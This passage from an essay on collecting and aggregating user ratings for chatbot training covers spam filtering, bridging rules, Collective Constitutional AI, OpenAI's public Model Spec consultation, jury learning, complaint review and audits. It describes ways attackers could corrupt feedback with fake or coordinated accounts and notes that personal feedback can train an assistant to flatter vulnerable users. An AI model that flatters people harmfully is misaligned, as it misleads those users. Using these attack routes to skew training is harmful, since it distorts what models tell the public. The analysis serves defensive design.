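The method needs a lot of data to recover a small group's answers, though. With five ratings per question, it recovered the minority's answers 92 per cent of the time when the minority was 30 per cent of raters. For a minority of 10 per cent, it would have needed more than 15 ratings per question to do as well. If five raters are assigned at random, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of them belongs to a group that size.

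In tests with real people, models trained on the method's output predicted each group's views on politeness better than models trained on raw or conventionally combined ratings, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. The method also has to assign each rater to a group. A developer could ask people about their backgrounds or infer the groups from how people rate, though the experiments used only groups that were already known. The method treats anyone who disagrees with their own group as unreliable, so it can represent a minority's views separately but still discount dissenters within that minority.

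The spammers in the simulations answered at random, unlike a coordinated attacker. If 20 fake accounts claimed to belong to a group with 15 genuine raters and all gave the same answers, the method would probably treat those answers as the group's real view and class the genuine members as spammers. The method also produces a separate answer for each group, so a developer with one shared chatbot still has to choose how to combine them.

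Bridging rules reward answers that people in opposing camps both like. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simple version that ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. It also describes Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds context to posts. X estimates the main division among raters from their votes and shows a note only if people on both sides find it helpful. This keeps a majority from outvoting a minority, but it also blocks anything that only the minority supports. The accurate answer about a Vietnamese blogger's arrest would therefore fail if government supporters formed the other camp. An attacker can also pose as a member of the opposing camp by voting with it on other subjects, then approve a chosen answer so that it appears to have support from both sides. Hoang and colleagues cite claims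 that disinformation groups have already infiltrated Community Notes.

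## Is it better to invite raters, or to limit what ratings decide?

Caps, medians and proportional shares all start with ratings from whoever chose to give them. A developer can instead invite the raters, so that attackers can't volunteer, or let anyone rate but limit what the ratings decide. Inviting raters works best for questions about how a shared chatbot should treat everyone, because a sample can represent users who never rate answers. It is a poor way to find faults, since a panel of 1,000 will probably never see the one answer that deletes a customer's accounts. Letting anyone report faults works better for that, as long as the people who report a fault don't also decide how to fix it.

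Inviting raters at random gives fake accounts little influence, as in the survey of the college chatbot's users. The home-care agency could still bribe panel members, but it would first have to identify them.

A small group also gets few places on the panel, but the developer can invite more of its members. If 1 per cent of users are low-income students, a panel of 1,000 will include about ten of them, and the estimate of their views will have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Inviting 200 such students would cut that to about 7 points, and the developer could still count them as 1 per cent of the total so that they don't get extra votes. But it would need to know who they are before sending the invitations, and some people will decline.

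### A constitution from the public

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against the principles in a written constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write the principles.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools didn't cover. They excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

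Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Using criteria set in advance, the team removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and reworded others to keep them, leaving 275. One removed statement would have had the AI report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

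The software then sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The team scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated shares of the groups that agreed with it:

$$\text{consensus}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If everyone in the larger group accepted a statement but only 70 per cent of the smaller group did, it would score 0.70 and fail, although almost nine in ten participants accepted it. The team chose this cutoff only because they wanted 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

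*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers the objection, because the smaller opinion group can block a statement, but it doesn't protect smaller minorities. If disabled people made up a tenth of each group and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, it would still pass with a score of $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. Minorities can get their own principles adopted only if most other people agree, as happened with accessibility for disabled people.

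Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which came from the public. The constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, including disability. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people who compared them found no significant difference in helpfulness. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer.

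The experiment is good evidence that public input needn't make a chatbot less capable or more prejudiced. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure how closely the model followed its principles. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. People might readily agree that a chatbot should respect both a user's independence and her family's needs, but the care-home question is hard because those principles conflict. The participants' principles applied only to the experimental model, since Anthropic's commercial Claude models used the company's own constitution at the time.

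### OpenAI asks the public, then decides

In 2025, OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec, the published document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All participants had to read English. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained the rankings.

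OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate support for the Spec because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

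Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, reproduces one adopted change. The change clarified that the chatbot may write political content for a broad audience about any topic, politician or party, as long as the content doesn't exploit particular people's characteristics to manipulate them.

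OpenAI did not adopt two popular suggestions. Many participants wanted the chatbot to tailor political content more closely to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) observes that the company kept the final decision.

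OpenAI had a good reason for its first refusal, because someone who reads one tailored message can't see the effect of sending millions. But OpenAI could have given the panel that argument and asked again. It also didn't ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. Because OpenAI never agreed to be bound, the panel supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority in Coyne's sense.

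OpenAI's procedure was much the same in 2026. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to the spec, staff from several departments approve them, and public feedback is one of several reasons for making them.

OpenAI has at least published the panel's data. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria, and others were drafted in advance. The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and they admit that this version often reflects the biases of the panel's dominant views.

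One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list includes a request to explain the Islamic context and another to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, but the short version includes neither. When Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new answers, the short one matched the crowd's overall ranking of two answers 76 per cent of the time, and the full one 75 per cent. A developer that checked only this accuracy wouldn't notice that the short version had dropped both requests.

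Inviting raters also lets a developer give more weight to criteria that few people have rated. For the full list, Hitzig and colleagues multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one participant writes and rates 10 out of 10 counts for 10, while one that 16 people rate 4 on average counts for only 8. This gives a lone dissenter a real chance of being heard, but on an open channel an attacker could exploit the rule by submitting as many criteria as they liked.

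Larger panels are possible but expensive. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries, and its public dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, more than twice as many judgments as Meta collected from BlenderBot 3's users.

Other projects try to reach more people by having models fill in their views. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used a model to turn answers from a representative survey of 92 countries into artificial preferences between chatbot replies. Attackers can't flood a survey that is already complete, but the people who took it never saw the replies they supposedly prefer. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents briefly interview people to represent them on AI policy. In its fourth message, the agent promises, "I will do my best to represent you!" People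 have little reason to trust that promise unless they can see and correct what the agent later says for them.

### Reserving seats on a jury

A developer that already has ratings from many people can still choose whose ratings should decide the outcome. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed a way to do this for software that detects toxic comments. They trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate an unrated comment. The developer then describes a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four racial groups. The software draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

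The developer can change the jury to suit the subject, for example by adding members of religious groups when a comment is about religion. The software can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, which shows the developer how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries of raters. The moderators chose 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original dataset would have supplied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors. Their juries changed 14 per cent of the software's decisions. This is evidence that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new decisions were better.

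Jury learning requires developers to specify how many jury seats each group gets, a choice that majority voting leaves implicit. Coyne classifies jury learning as a method that gives raters authority. That seems too generous, because developers still make that choice and the jurors never consider the comment being judged. A model predicts what they would say.

Reserved seats help small groups whose members appear in the data, but they also help impostors. Suppose 20 of 10,000 raters say they are non-binary, and the developer reserves one of 12 seats for that group. If an attacker opens 20 more accounts and claims the same identity for them, those accounts will fill the seat half the time. That would give the attacker about 4 per cent of the jury's votes on average, compared with 0.2 per cent if every rater counted equally. Jury learning is therefore safer with annotators whose identities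 the developer has checked. It also has to predict each person's views, which takes more ratings than most users will ever provide.

### Feedback that changes only your own assistant

If a rating affects only the assistant of the person who gave it, a brigade of coordinated raters can distort only its own members' assistants. The home-care agency could keep giving its false claims a thumbs-up without changing what the woman asking about her father sees. OpenAI already lets users change many defaults, including the chatbot's tone, level of detail and point of view, but they can't override OpenAI's hard safety rules.

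Personal control helps people who know they want something unusual. The man who believes that children owe their parents care at home could have an assistant that takes this duty seriously, without imposing it on anyone else. Personal control does much less for low-income students who have never heard of the Pell Grant, because they can't ask their chatbot to mention it. Someone still has to choose what the chatbot does before a user changes it, and OpenAI calls these defaults "powerful".

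Personal feedback can also make flattery worse. An assistant that learns only from one vulnerable person can learn to give harmful encouragement because that person approves of it and there is no sensible majority to outweigh them. To limit the danger, a developer could let ratings adjust tone and length but not honesty. In its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly lets a user's style influence the chatbot's style, but wants a change in the chatbot's factual stance to require an explicit instruction.

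Very little of the democratic case for ratings applies to this arrangement. If a chatbot demeans disabled people by default, each disabled user has to correct it separately, and new users will meet the same fault. The developer could study the corrections to find common problems, but only if users allow it to see them. OpenAI's account of its rules gives no results on whether personal feedback protects users better than shared feedback, so this comparison still needs a trial.

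### Using complaints to start a review

A thumbs-down could send a conversation to a human reviewer instead of directly affecting training. The developer would change the model only if the reviewer found the complaint justified. Suppose supporters of the Vietnamese government press thumbs-down 1,000 times on an accurate answer about a blogger's arrest. Their ratings have no effect once a reviewer confirms that the arrest took place. If the answer had been wrong, one dissident's complaint would have been enough to get it corrected.

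Attackers can still use fake complaints to keep staff from reading honest ones. If staff can read 500 complaints a day and receive 2,000 honest ones, each has a 25 per cent chance of being read. Adding 8,000 fake complaints cuts that to 5 per cent. The developer can reduce the damage by treating all complaints about the same answer as one case. If the honest complaints concern 400 answers and the fake ones all concern a single other answer, staff have 401 cases and can examine every one. An attacker who complained about thousands of different answers could still overwhelm staff, so the developer would also need to limit how many complaints each account can make.

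The main cost is labour. If a company received 1.2 million ratings a week and spent one minute on each, it would need 500 full-time reviewers. Reading a random 1 per cent would take five people, but would miss most rare faults. A model could choose which complaints to send to staff, though it might overlook the same errors as the chatbot.

This approach preserves much of the accountability of an open channel, because a well-founded complaint can succeed without popular support. But it doesn't give users a say in questions of value. When the man objects to the care-home answer, a reviewer who finds no factual mistake may close the case. A developer that received many such objections could put the question to a representative panel. The complaints would then help decide what the panel discussed, but their number wouldn't decide the outcome.

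OpenAI says that public complaints are one reason it updates the Model Spec, and that many changes have resulted from public feedback. It doesn't report what share of complaints leads to a change, or any test comparing this approach with training directly on ratings.

### Sending each question to different raters

Coyne's main proposal is to collect separate judgments about facts, offensiveness, style and political controversy, with raters in the role that suits each. Under his scheme, four complaints about the care-home answer would go to different people:

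| Complaint | Subject | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong about what Medicare covers | Fact | People who know the rules |
| It describes the father as a burden | Offensiveness | A sample that reflects the community's standards |
| It sounds too formal | Style | The developer, perhaps after asking customers |
| It takes sides on whether the government should pay for care | Political controversy | A representative panel with authority |

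Two hundred purchased thumbs-ups could then no longer settle a question about Medicare. They might still influence tone, but the developer can limit how much tone matters. Suppose tone makes up a tenth of an answer's total score, and all scores run from 0 to 1. An attacker who controlled the tone score could change the total by at most 0.1, so an answer that led by 0.2 on accuracy and safety would stay ahead.

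Separate judgments can also help minorities, because the developer would record what share of people find a phrase offensive, not only what the majority thinks. Coyne adds that the developer may have reason to give some groups extra weight when it wants evidence of community opinion or gives raters authority. A thumbs-down alone doesn't provide separate judgments, because it doesn't show whether the user objects to the facts, the wording or the politics. The developer would have to ask the user or have a model guess.

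Whoever sorts the complaints has considerable power. If someone complains that an answer makes care homes sound too pleasant, the developer could call this a matter of style and decide it alone, or call it a factual question and send it to experts, some of whom might work for care homes. This power would be easier to challenge if the developer published examples of how it sorts complaints.

Coyne accepts that his scheme would need more computing power, and that too many separate processes would eventually do more harm than good. The scheme also leaves open what to do when the processes disagree, for example when experts call an answer accurate and the community calls it offensive. He replies that any single score already hides a decision about such conflicts. He suggests that the developer ask whether raters should settle these conflicts too, and in what role. This makes the choice explicit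 but doesn't settle who should make it.

Coyne's proposal is conceptual and he reports no trial of the whole scheme, but he cites research in which separate judgments about different qualities worked better than one overall judgment. There is also some evidence that people in opposing political camps can approve of the same answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 Americans each judged four AI answers on political issues. For all 20 issues, at least one answer had an approval score above 0.60 from both sides. The participants had signed up for paid research on the website Prolific, so they weren't a random sample of the public. Approval from two large camps can also hide the objections of a small group, and an answer that both camps like may still be false.

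### Publishing, auditing and appealing

Even with panels and reviews, developers still remove some contributions, so outsiders need a way to check what they remove. Collective Constitutional AI and CoVal both explain their rules for removal and release data, so readers can dispute whether the rules were fair. CoVal, for instance, used language models to delete comments such as "+1", along with criteria that were unclear, contradictory or largely irrelevant to the prompt.

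Publishing rules is safer when the developer invites the raters, because an attacker who reads the rules still can't join. On an open channel, trolls could use an exact cutoff for trust scores to work out how many harmless ratings they need to submit. A developer could announce the general rule in advance and publish the cutoff after each update. This would help groups that can see how a rule affects them, such as speakers of African American English who learn that a classifier of abusive language decides whose ratings count. Publishing the rules takes little effort, but it won't fix a bad rule unless the developer is willing to change it.

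An audit could measure how the rule affects each group. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 6 per cent of honest people who write in standard English and 19 per cent of those who write in African American English. An auditor who checked 500 honest users from each group would find the 13-point gap with a margin of error of about 4 points. With only 20 speakers of African American English, the margin would be about 17 points, so the auditor might see no clear difference. Audits therefore protect large minorities better than small ones. They also require sensitive information about users, and someone has to judge which ratings were honest.

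An audit can keep a developer from using attacks as an excuse to discard criticism, though it doesn't stop attacks by itself. The auditor could train one reward model with the removed ratings and another without them, then compare which answers each one scores higher. If most of the differences concerned one religion or one political party, the developer would have to explain why. The audit would best support the democratic case if the auditor were independent and published the findings.

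Appeals would help people whom the audit missed. The drag performers whose accounts Facebook suspended in 2014 at least knew what had happened, while a user whose thumbs-down is discarded may never find out. But notifying people that a filter has removed their ratings also alerts attackers that they need a new method.

Appeals can restore more attackers than honest users. Suppose a filter removes 500 honest accounts and 500 hostile ones. Only 50 of the honest users appeal, and reviewers restore 40 of them. The attackers automate their appeals, so all 500 hostile accounts appeal, and reviewers wrongly restore 50. These numbers are invented. Meta's filtering experiments didn't include appeals, so a trial would have to measure how often each kind of user appeals and how often reviewers are wrong.

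Developers could avoid much of this problem by hearing appeals about answers instead of accounts. If the disability charity learned that a filter had removed its members' ratings, it could send the developer the answers the members had objected to and explain what was wrong. The developer could then correct the answers without having to verify every member's account.
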